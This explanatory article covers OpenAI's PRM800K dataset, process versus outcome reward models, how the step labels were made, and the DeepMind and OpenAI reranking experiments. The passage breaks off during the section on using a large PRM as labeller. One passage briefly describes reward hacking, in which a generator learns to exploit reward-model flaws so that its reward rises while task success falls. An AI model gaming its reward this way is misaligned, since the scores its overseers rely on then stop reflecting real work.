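# Human step-level labels in PRM800K and the later turn away from process reward models

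## Background: rewarding the answer or rewarding each step

PRM800K is a dataset of about 800,000 human judgements, each on one step of a mathematics solution written by a language model. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released it with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) and used it to train a process reward model, which scores a solution step by step. Other groups soon found ways to produce such judgements without people. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek instead trained its model R1 to reason using problems whose final answers a program can check, with no learned reward model scoring its work on those problems. This history bears on whether models' ability to reason comes more from careful human judgement of their reasoning or from a large supply of problems with known answers.

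### Written solutions and checkable answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a mathematics problem, it can state the answer immediately or first write out a solution, usually one step to a line. Writing the steps can help the model reach the right answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion parameters both ways. It solved 20.6% of test problems when it wrote the steps first and 5.2% when it gave only the answer.

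Those problems came from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had human writers compose. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, or 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Every answer in GSM8K is a whole number, so a program can grade a solution by comparing its final answer with the reference. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, and one of the three samples they print seems to have one. Six people drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of 36 sodas, which leaves 14, but the reference solution adds a stray 3 to the total drunk and arrives at 11.

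Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) assembled a harder set of problems in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. MATH has 12,500 problems from high school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each comes with a worked solution that gives the final answer in a marked box. A program extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the reference, treating 0.5 and 1/2, for example, as the same. The best model they tested solved 6.9% of the problems, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 out of a sample of 20. Written reasoning only helps a model that can already do it tolerably well. These models did worse on MATH when they wrote out steps before answering than when they answered at once, although training on the worked solutions did help them.

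### Two kinds of feedback, two kinds of reward model

Outcome supervision is training feedback that depends only on whether the final answer is right. When the answer can be checked automatically, a program can supply this feedback for as many solutions as a model can write. Process supervision is feedback on each step of the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate it, so they relied on people. A step label is a judgement, by a person or a machine, of whether one step is correct.

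A reward model is trained to score the output of another model, the generator. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) named the two main types in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole solution reaches the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels and gives a score after each step. Cobbe and colleagues had already trained an ORM, which they called a verifier. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark.

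Both types usually learn by minimising a cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. For an ORM and a single solution the loss is

$$L_{\text{ORM}} = -\left[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

where *y* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *r* is the probability of a right answer that the ORM predicts. If the ORM predicts 0.9 and the answer is right, the penalty is 0.11. If it predicts 0.9 and the answer is wrong, the penalty is 2.30. The PRM pays the same penalty once for every labelled step, and the loss adds them up:

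$$L_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$$

Here *K* is the number of labelled steps, *y*ᵢ is the label of step *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the predicted probability that step *i* is correct. *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives both formulas without the leading minus sign, so they are quantities to maximise. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes the minus sign.

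The ORMs of Cobbe and Lightman make a prediction after every token, although the formulas suggest only one per solution. Every token in a solution has the same training target, which is whether the final answer was marked correct. At test time, the prediction at the last token serves as the solution's score. Both types of model can therefore evaluate a solution at each point along the way, but they differ in the labels they learn from.

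In the problem about Beth's cookies, suppose the generator writes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, then 8 × 12 = 86, then 86 ÷ 16 = 5.375. The outcome label is 0 for the whole solution. The step labels are 1 and then 0, and they end there because Lightman and colleagues supervise only up to the first wrong step. Now suppose the generator adds the first two numbers in the problem, 4 + 2 = 6, and concludes that each person gets 6 cookies. The outcome label is 1 because 6 is right, but a person reading the step would mark it 0. A solution that passes as correct although its reasoning is wrong is called a false positive.

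Step labels looked attractive in 2022 and 2023 because they show which step is wrong, whereas with an outcome label this has to be inferred in training. They also penalise right answers reached by wrong reasoning, which Lightman and colleagues considered an advantage for safety as well as accuracy.

### Choosing a solution and training a generator

Researchers use reward models in two ways. One is to choose among finished solutions. In best-of-N, the generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer, with no change to the generator. The standard alternative is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the samples and needs no reward model. Cobbe and colleagues found that using a reward model (a "verifier") to choose among 100 samples per problem improved results on GSM8K about as much as making the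 generator 30 times larger.

The other use is reinforcement learning. The generator, also called the policy in this setting, writes solutions and receives a reward for each, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to make highly rewarded solutions more likely. An ORM can supply a reward at the end of a solution, while a PRM can supply one after every step. When a program can check the answers, developers can use its result as the reward instead of a reward model. DeepSeek did this for R1 with the GRPO algorithm, which compares each sampled solution with others to the same problem.

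A reward model that is good at choosing solutions may still be a poor source of rewards for reinforcement learning. This matters for interpreting the PRM800K results because Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models only by best-of-N and deliberately left training the generator with reinforcement learning to later work.

One reason a reward model's usefulness can differ between best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning is that best-of-N draws on a fixed population of solutions. A flaw in the reward model does harm only if one of the N samples exploits it. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to produce whatever scores well, including solutions that exploit flaws. This can lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises but performance on the task does not improve. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports an example in which the process reward on validation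 data kept rising during training while the success rate peaked and then fell.

Best-of-N can also over-optimise a reward model. The accuracy of Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter verifier rose up to about 400 samples and then began to fall, probably because larger pools contained more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats over-optimisation as a hazard of both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. However, best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged, so it can only select solutions that the generator was already liable to write.

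Even without reward hacking, a reward model that works well for choosing among solutions can also work poorly for training, because choosing needs only a correct ranking, whereas training needs the scores to be some distance apart. For example, a reward model might give 0.51 to every right solution the generator is likely to write and 0.50 to every wrong one, with extreme scores only for text the generator hardly ever produces. Best-of-N with this model would find a right solution whenever the samples contain one. But the generator would barely learn from training on these scores, because right and wrong solutions get nearly the same reward.

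Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this point. They show that the time a generator needs to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance over the solutions it is likely to write. Reducing that variance by a factor of a thousand raises the minimum training time tenfold. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be slower than training with a much less accurate one. The proof of this comparison between reward models assumes a simplified kind of policy, though experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with it. The proofs cover rewards for whole outputs, so they apply to PRMs only by analogy.

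Direct trials of PRMs in reinforcement learning have had mixed results. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that training with a PRM's step rewards could leave a model worse off than training with a plain reward for success. Wang and colleagues, however, found that reinforcement learning with their PRM raised the GSM8K accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1%, and that also using the PRM to choose among samples raised it to 89.1%. These results do not strictly conflict, because the baselines differed. Wang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with their PRM to reinforcement learning with an ORM, which reached 81.8%, while *On Designing Effective RL Reward* compared its PRM to a check on the answer itself, which is probably harder to beat.

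### From step scores to one score

To compare whole solutions, a PRM's list of step scores has to become a single number. Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and compute it as the product of the step scores, *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ. Wang and colleagues take the minimum, so that a solution is as good as its weakest step. The two rules often agree, but they need not:

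| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | twenty steps at 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Short | 0.99, 0.99, 0.60, 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The product favors the short solution and the minimum favors the long one. If each score is an accurate probability that the step is right, given that the earlier steps are right, the product is the better measure, because the long solution's twenty steps then have a 46% chance of containing an error, against 42% for the short solution. But if the PRM seldom gives even a correct step more than 0.97, the long solution may be flawless. In that case the product marks it down only for its length, and the 0.60 is the only real sign of an error in the table. Three fewer steps would reverse the product's ranking, since seventeen steps at 0.97 have a product of 0.60.

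Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this slight bias against longer solutions, but it made little difference in their data. When they chose among 1,860 samples for each of 500 MATH problems, taking the product of the step scores solved 78.2% of the problems and taking the minimum solved 77.6%, a gap of three problems. Those figures count steps that the labellers had marked as neutral, meaning ambiguous, as correct. With neutral steps counted as wrong, the product solved 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%.

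The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the labels mean. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM, Math-Shepherd, on Monte Carlo labels, which are produced automatically by sampling several continuations from a step and counting how many reach the right answer. The resulting score estimates the chance of eventual success given all the steps so far, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk repeatedly. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that using only the last step's score works better for PRMs of this type. For PRMs trained on human labels such as PRM800K, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last step's score alone does not do very well. A comparison between two PRMs can therefore depend partly on the scoring rule, and *StrictPRMBench* (2026) isolates this effect by changing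 the rule while keeping the samples and the PRM fixed.

A similar choice arises in reinforcement learning, where the algorithm normally adds up the rewards for the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests using the logarithm of each step's score as the reward. The sum is then the logarithm of the product of the scores, and every doubtful step lowers it. If the reward were the raw score, the long solution in the table would total 19.4 and the short one 3.57, and a generator could raise its reward just by writing more steps.

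### The order of events

- March 2021: Hendrycks and colleagues publish MATH.
- October 2021: Cobbe and colleagues publish GSM8K, together with the first verifier trained on its answers.
- May 2023: OpenAI releases PRM800K.
- December 2023: Wang and colleagues publish Math-Shepherd, with step labels that need no human annotators.
- September 2024: OpenAI announces o1, a reasoning model, which is to say a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before it answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) links the rise of reinforcement learning for reasoning to the success of o1 and of DeepSeek's model.
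- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, whose rewards on reasoning problems come from fixed rules, chiefly a check of the final answer.

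## How the PRM800K labels were made

Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to the problems in MATH, then hired people to rate each step as positive, neutral or negative. One published record from the project is dated July 2022 and another January 2023, so the work took at least six months. It yielded 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Before training, the team excluded labels collected for quality control and labels from tasks that a labeller could not complete. This left about 800,000 labels, which gave the dataset its name, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Other sources give different totals because they count different units. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), for instance, gives 369,000 samples for a version with the duplicates removed.

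### What the ratings meant

OpenAI's instructions for the main phase called the three ratings Great, Okay and Bad, which appear in the data as 1, 0 and −1. A Great step had to be correct, fit the steps before it, and be something a smart person might reasonably try. It also had to be easy to verify, within about 30 seconds. Labellers could use a calculator or look up a trigonometric identity. If they felt they needed pencil and paper, they were to mark the step Bad, even if it was true, because the model had not explained it well enough.

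An Okay step was correct and easy to verify but contributed nothing. It might restate the problem, offer encouragement or stall. The instructions illustrated stalling with the problem of finding the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If a solution starts by listing 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, its first lines deserve Great, because the last digits repeat in a cycle of four and the list helps reveal it. The labeller should switch to Okay somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, since the pattern should be clear by then. Bad covered false statements, gibberish, obvious dead ends and appeals to diagrams that did not exist. One false claim made a step Bad even if the rest of it was right.

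A step label in PRM800K is partly a judgement of how readable and useful the step is. A true but terse step gets the same −1 as an arithmetic mistake, while a sensible idea that later fails can still get a 1, because OpenAI wanted models to learn to recover from false starts. Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in their paper as a sign of ambiguity, but the instructions reserved it for steps that were true and did not advance the solution, so it is reasonable to count neutral steps as correct when scoring a solution. OpenAI's announcement of the release, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), presented the method as a way to get reasoning that humans endorse, which in practice meant reasoning that met these criteria.

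Which step contains an error can also be a matter of convention. One example in the instructions is a solution to *x*² + *x* = 0 that first factors the left side into *x*(*x* + 1). It then divides by *x*, on the condition that *x* is not 0, to get *x* + 1 = 0, and concludes that *x* = −1. The factoring is Great and the division is Great or perhaps Okay, since neither line is false. The solution omits the case *x* = 0, and labellers were to place the error in the last line, where the omission becomes final. OpenAI told labellers that they did not have to be fully systematic about grey areas between ratings. They could mark a step Unsure if the instructions did not cover it, but were to do so sparingly.

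### The labellers and what they saw

The labellers came through Scale, a company that supplies human annotation to AI developers. Most people cannot check competition mathematics at the required speed, and recruitment took several attempts. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk with the same title as the announcement, Lightman (2023) said that the team ended up with doctoral students in mathematics and physics who wanted a job like a teaching assistant's that paid a little more. He expected labellers to be harder to find as the mathematics got harder, because supervising solutions to Olympiad problems takes people who can handle such problems.

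Labellers saw the problem and its correct final answer, but not the worked solution that MATH provides. Lightman and colleagues withheld the worked solution to avoid biasing labellers towards one route, whereas Uesato and colleagues had shown it to the annotators of their much smaller dataset. Lightman and colleagues provided the final answer because it can help labellers notice their own misunderstandings. Seeing the answer may also have made labellers more willing to accept a doubtful step that led to the right answer, although step labels are supposed to catch such mistakes.

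For quality control, OpenAI's researchers took a set of solutions and marked which steps a labeller could reasonably call wrong. Before the main phase, each candidate labelled 30 of these solutions, and the researchers admitted those who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They then mixed another 10 to 20 such solutions into each round of work without telling labellers which ones they were. They dropped labellers whose quality slipped too far and wrote teaching material about common mistakes for the others.

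### From alternative steps to whole solutions

In the first phase, the generator proposed several next steps at each point in a solution, and the labeller rated them all. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none were positive. If all the proposals were bad, the labeller could write a step instead.

*Excerpt from OpenAI's PRM800K process supervision dataset* (Birch-san, 2023), posted by a GitHub user, shows one record from this phase. The problem asks how many two-digit positive integers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. There are twelve, from 10 to 98. The generator offered seven opening steps, three of which reworded the same suggestion, to look for numbers two more than a multiple of 8. Further on, three of its seven proposals were "Let's try n=3." The labeller gave up on that batch and wrote a step proposing to keep trying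 numbers until one had three digits. The finished solution had 11 steps. Reaching it took the labeller just over 18 minutes and 35 rated proposals.

Lightman and colleagues found the procedure cumbersome because, as in this record, alternatives were repetitive and solutions could contain long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. They stopped using it after collecting about 40,000 labels, about 5% of PRM800K.

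In phase 2 the generator wrote whole solutions in advance. The labeller went through each one from the top and stopped at the first bad step, except to rate some alternatives to it. Stopping there saved time and kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of feedback show whether a solution contains an error, and the step labels also show where the first one is. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage. Lightman and colleagues also argued that stopping at the first error keeps the human effort comparable for the two kinds of supervision, since a person without an answer key must find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

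### Choosing which solutions people read

The generator could write far more solutions than anyone could afford to label, and many of them contained obvious errors that the PRM could already detect. Lightman and colleagues wanted to spend their labellers' time on solutions that fooled it. They divided phase 2 into ten rounds, which they called generations, and each one went as follows:

1. The generator writes N solutions to each problem.
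2. A program compares each final answer with the reference and keeps the solutions that got it wrong.
3. The best PRM so far scores these wrong-answer solutions.
4. The highest-scoring ones, which the team called convincing, go to the labellers.
5. The team retrains the PRM on all the labels collected to date.

The team tried two versions of the fourth stage. One took the same number of solutions from every problem, and the other took the highest-scoring solutions overall, so some problems contributed more than others. Using a model's current weaknesses to choose what people label next is called active learning. Here, a solution with a wrong answer must contain a mistake, so if the PRM rates every step highly, it is wrong about at least one of them, and labeling the solution is sure to correct that error.

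That certainty comes from the second stage, outcome supervision. The team used checkable answers to choose which solutions labellers read. Without them, it would have had only the PRM's scores. Even with the finished PRM, the top-scoring sample was right for 78% of the test problems, so selecting by score alone would have sent labellers mostly sound solutions. When an audience member asked Lightman about mathematical proofs, he replied that step labels suit them well because people can check each step even when there is no final answer to compare. Labellers could rate proofs this way, but the team would have needed another method for choosing which ones to rate.

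The team could afford to collect the full dataset only once, so it did not compare its selected solutions with randomly chosen ones at full scale. A smaller experiment, in which the large PRM supplied the labels instead of people, suggested that selecting solutions made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

Selection also left PRM800K with few correct solutions. Only 14.2% end in a correct answer, but 73.1% of the steps are correct, because a wrong solution usually begins with several good steps and the labelling stops soon after it goes wrong. In phase 1, labellers continued each solution from the better proposed steps, and 85.1% of solutions ended correctly, although only 58.6% of the proposed steps were correct. In phase 2, 13.2% of solutions ended correctly and 74.1% of steps were correct. Some of the correct solutions in phase 2 were included deliberately,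 and others because the program had marked a right answer wrong.

### One labelled solution

The example OpenAI published with the data shows how little of a solution a labeller might review. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. Since 200,000 = 2⁶ × 5⁵, and 20! contains eighteen factors of 2 but only four of 5, the answer is 2⁶ × 5⁴ = 40,000.

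The generator's solution has 16 steps. The first gives the goal of finding the largest integer that divides both 20! and 200,000, and the second proposes factoring both numbers into primes. The labeller rated both steps 0. The third step contains the false equation 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴. Those expressions equal 320,000, so the labeller rated the step −1 and left the remaining 13 steps unlabelled. Most of those later steps are sound. The generator counts the factors of 2 and 5 in 20! correctly, but carries the early mistake through to a final answer of 320,000, which cannot be a factor of 200,000 because it is larger.

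The labeller rated four alternatives to the third step. One repeated the false factorisation with more working and got −1. The other three only suggested ways to begin and got 0. The record has seven labels, none of them positive.

This solution comes from generation 9, late in the project, and the PRM had given it a score of 0.011, so it was hardly convincing in the ordinary sense. The ranking can only pick the highest-scoring wrong solutions available, and by then the PRM had been retrained on several rounds of labels and may have given few wrong solutions high scores.

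### Time and cost

The labeller spent 278 seconds on this record. If every solution in the raw set took as long, the total would be about 7,850 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. Every $10 of hourly pay would add $78,500 to the cost, before Scale's margin. Extrapolating by label gives a higher total. The record has seven labels, which is about 40 seconds each, and at that rate 1,085,590 labels would take about 12,000 hours. Both totals are only illustrations because they come from a single record. The recorded time may also include work that produced no step labels, because the phase 2 instructions asked labellers to assess machine-written explanations of the error and to write their own if none was adequate.

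Lightman and colleagues published neither an average time nor a total cost, but the raw files record the time spent on each solution, so anyone can calculate the average. Lightman called the collection very expensive and said the underlying problem was scaling, since the cost of human labels rises in proportion to their number. He had considered having GPT-4 label the steps, but found the evidence inconclusive in mid-2023, when the base model often accepted obviously false mathematics as correct.

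### Errors in the labels

Some of the labels are wrong. In the phase 1 record that Birch-san posted, the labeller gave a neutral rating (0) to a proposed step that called 26 a three-digit integer. In the same batch, the labeller gave a −1 to the claim that all numbers of the form 8*n* + 2 have two digits, but a 0 to a near-copy of it. Users of the data noticed such problems early. The queries listed in Ecosyste.ms' *openai/prm800k issues and pull requests* include one about whether the training data is incorrect and another about whether the step ratings are correct.

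It is much less clear how common the errors are. *VersaPRM* (2025) puts the accuracy of PRM800K at around 80%, but cites only a discussion among users of the repository. It is also unclear whether the 80% refers to whole solutions or individual labels. *VersaPRM* compares it with an estimate of 75% for its own machine-labelled data, based on a manual check of 90 whole solutions. If 80% of the solutions in PRM800K have entirely correct labels, then about 98% of the individual labels are right, assuming about 11 labels per solution and independent errors. If the figure refers to individual labels, about 160,000 of the 800,000 are wrong.

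A proper estimate would need experts to relabel a random sample. Agreement between labellers would be a partial substitute, and *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) notes that high agreement is hard to achieve when people judge reasoning step by step. The raw release allows some measurement of agreement, since OpenAI gave the same quality-control solutions to many labellers and left their ratings in the files.

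The error rate matters for how others use the dataset. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) flipped some of the PRM800K labels at random before training on them. PRMs that output a score directly were highly sensitive to this noise, while PRMs that first write out an assessment of the solution were robust. Real mistakes are probably more common on steps that are hard to judge, rather than random, and a PRM could learn to repeat a consistent mistake.

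Researchers also use the human labels to judge automatic ones, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) does with labels from PRM800K's test portion. When a human label is wrong, a correct automatic label is counted as an error. If the more pessimistic reading of the 80% figure is right, a flawless labelling method would score only 80%.

### The 500 test problems and the answer checker

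Lightman and colleagues worried that a reward model trained on many solutions to MATH's 7,500 training problems would overfit, learning the peculiarities of those problems instead of how to judge solutions in general. They therefore moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set, expanding it to 12,000, and tested only on the remaining 500, which they picked uniformly at random.

Other developers adopted these 500 problems as a benchmark called MATH-500, and DeepSeek reported R1's score on it. The smaller test takes less compute to run but is less precise. For a model that solves 78% of the problems, the 95% margin of error from the choice of problems is about ±3.6 percentage points, compared with ±1.1 points for the original 5,000. A model trained on PRM800K can't be fairly tested on the original set, because its training data includes solutions to nine-tenths of those problems.

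OpenAI released its answer-checking program along with the labels. The program builds on Hendrycks and colleagues' checker for MATH and adds a symbolic algebra library to test whether two expressions are equal. OpenAI designed it to be conservative, so it sometimes rejects a correct answer, though less often than the original did. It also occasionally accepts a wrong one. During the collection of PRM800K, a wrongly rejected answer could send a sound solution to a labeller, who could then mark every step correct. In reinforcement learning that uses the program's result as the reward, nobody reads the solution, so the generator gets no reward for a correct answer that the program rejects.

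## Reranking experiments with human step labels

Two studies tested what human step labels add to outcome labels. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that step labels made almost no difference to final-answer accuracy on grade school word problems. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for step labels on competition problems. Both studies used generators that predate reasoning models, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. But much of the early case for PRMs rested on these two experiments, whose results appear to conflict.

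### DeepMind's test on grade school problems

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model. They started the generator either with few-shot prompting, using five worked examples, or with supervised fine-tuning on the written solutions that come with GSM8K. They count fine-tuning as process supervision because it trains the model to imitate every step of a human solution.

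The generator then produced 96 solutions to each of 1,319 test problems. The team chose among them by majority vote or by a vote that weighted each solution by its reward model score.

The study uses two measures of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems on which the chosen answer is wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The generator correctly found 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12. The answer is right, so this solution counts towards trace error but not final-answer error. To estimate trace error, the team paid people to check 200 correctly answered problems for each model.

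Annotators also labelled the steps for the PRM, marking the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that was false or that would have to be undone for the solution to succeed. Every earlier step counted as correct and every later one as wrong. After cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The team trained the ORM on 96 solutions to every training problem, about 680,000 in all. Because the step-labelled set was so small, they started the PRM from the finished ORM and trained it further with a very low learning rate. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a few step labels to many outcome labels.

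| Generator starts from | Further training on | Choice of solution | Final-answer error | Trace error (range across raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Five examples | Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Five examples | ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Written solutions | None | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
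| Written solutions | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Written solutions | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Written solutions | Final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Written solutions | ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Written solutions | PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

With the same generator, final-answer error was 14.8% with ORM reranking and 14.1% with PRM reranking, a difference of nine problems out of 1,319 that chance could easily produce. The generator given only five written solutions did nearly as well, at 16.6%. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome supervision is the more label-efficient choice when only the answer matters, since it needs one to four tokens of human-supplied text per problem, compared with hundreds for a written solution.

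The step labels themselves contributed little to the improvement in reasoning, though the headline comparison makes their effect look larger. It compares a best trace error of 12.4% for models trained directly on final answers with 3.8% for the process-based method, which used the PRM both in training and to choose solutions. But the 12.4% applies only to the generator that started from five examples. When the generator started from human-written solutions, was then trained on final answers, and used the ORM to choose, trace error was 3.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating human solutions and from reranking with a reward model of either type. Replacing the ORM with the PRM for the same generator lowered trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%, or by about two solutions in 200.

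These figures are also averages over raters who often disagreed. The low end of each range counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found an error, and the high end counts it if either did. Out of 200 solutions, the range is roughly 4 to 46 for the 12.4% model and 1 to 14 for the 3.8% model. The process-based method produced fewer flawed solutions by either count, but only about three fewer when both raters had to find an error.

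Annotators gave the same verdict on 87% of these solutions, but most of the solutions were sound, so annotators would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. It was 0.915 when annotators looked for the first mistake in the training solutions. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear-cut mistake, while a bad step on the way to a right answer can be subtle. It can also be trivial, as when one annotator marked a solution wrong because of a blank line before the answer.

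### What the ORM had learned

The ORM may have performed about as well as the PRM because outcome labels had taught it to judge steps. On 913 steps from validation solutions, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels only 77% of the time, even though it was trained on outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's answer.

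Part of that gap would appear with any sensible ORM. If a solution goes wrong at its fifth step, the human label for the first step is "correct" and the outcome label is "wrong", but nothing in the first step reveals the later mistake. An ORM that rates the first step highly will therefore match the human label rather than the outcome label, the kind it was trained on. The last step is a fairer test because the two labels differ there only when a solution reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. The ORM agreed more with the human labels on last steps too, so it had apparently learned to reject some of these false positives. But the validation set has only 162 solutions, so this result probably depends on a handful of cases.

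Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might be specific to their dataset, and later work supports the warning. In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) found that an ORM approximates a PRM better when its training data comes from a larger generator and an easier task. Their explanation is that an ORM's score partway through a solution estimates the chance that the generator it was trained on will finish correctly. If that generator nearly always fails at division, the ORM gives a division problem a low score before the generator has written anything. In their experiments, ORMs scored intermediate steps too low and flagged valid ones as errors. Uesato and colleagues had used a 70-billion-parameter generator on grade school arithmetic, which was close to the best case for an ORM.

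### A small trial of reinforcement learning

The DeepMind study also used its reward models to train the generator through expert iteration. In each round, the generator writes many solutions, a rule selects which to keep, and the generator is trained to imitate those. Uesato and colleagues compared three selection rules. The first kept solutions with the correct final answer. The second kept the solution with the highest ORM score out of 96. The third built a solution one step at a time, each time keeping the candidate step with the highest PRM score out of 96.

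The clearest comparison uses a single solution per problem, without reranking. The generator trained on written solutions began with a final-answer error of 41.1%. Further training lowered this to 35.0% when the reward came from checking the final answer, 34.4% when it came from the PRM and 31.2% when it came from the ORM. The two reward models gave about equal results when the team sampled 96 solutions and chose among them. Human step labels thus gave no visible advantage over outcome labels as a source of reward, although both types of reward model did better than checking the answer directly.

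The PRM had to select step by step while the ORM selected whole solutions, so differences between their results could come from either the reward model or the search method. In separate reranking tests, choosing step by step raised the PRM's final-answer error by about one point, largely because all 96 proposals sometimes contained the same mistake. The team also picked the best of five training rounds by its error on the test problems, which makes all the reinforcement learning results look slightly better than they should.

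### OpenAI's test on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues started from the base version of GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict text, and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material. They built the generator, the ORM and the PRM from this model. The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 held-out MATH problems, and each method selected one solution per problem.

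The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of the 500 problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM did best at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number rose. Combining the PRM with voting made no noticeable difference.

Lightman and colleagues also divided the problems into fifths by how often the generator solved them, and found the PRM ahead in every fifth. On the easiest problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of samples increased, while the PRM held steady. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had declined similarly on GSM8K.

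The generator simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° correctly in only about two of its 1,860 attempts (0.1%), but the PRM ranked a correct one first. In another problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The probability is 1/3, because Bob chooses from six balls and two of them have the colour Alice gave him. The generator's solution left out the second ball of that colour and got 1/6, and the PRM failed to detect the mistake.

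Lightman and colleagues say that this large-scale comparison isn't a clean test of step labels against outcome labels. They wanted the strongest reward model of each type, so they trained the two on different solutions. The PRM learned from the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K, which the team had selected largely because they were convincing and wrong. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, more than ten times as many. Selection probably helped the PRM and quantity probably helped the ORM, and the final scores don't separate these effects from the effect of the labels. Training the ORM on PRM800K's solutions would not have fixed this, since so few of them end in a right answer. The team tried adding randomly sampled solutions to that set, but this didn't improve the ORM.

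The ORM's training labels also marked solutions as good when they reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Whether to blame outcome supervision for these false positives depends on the domain, because some kinds of problem are much easier than others to get right by accident.

### The large PRM as labeller

Labelling enough solutions by hand for a cleaner test would have cost too much, so the team used the large PRM in place of people. They took smaller models, with about 200 times less computation in their pretraining, and sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator. They then trained three kinds of reward model on identical solutions:

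- one learned from the large PRM's step labels, up to the first wrong step
- one learned from the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution, which was "correct" only if every step passed
- one learned from a check of the final answer.

The large PRM tended to score steps slightly too favorably. To compensate, Lightman and colleagues counted a step as wrong whenever the PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being wrong.

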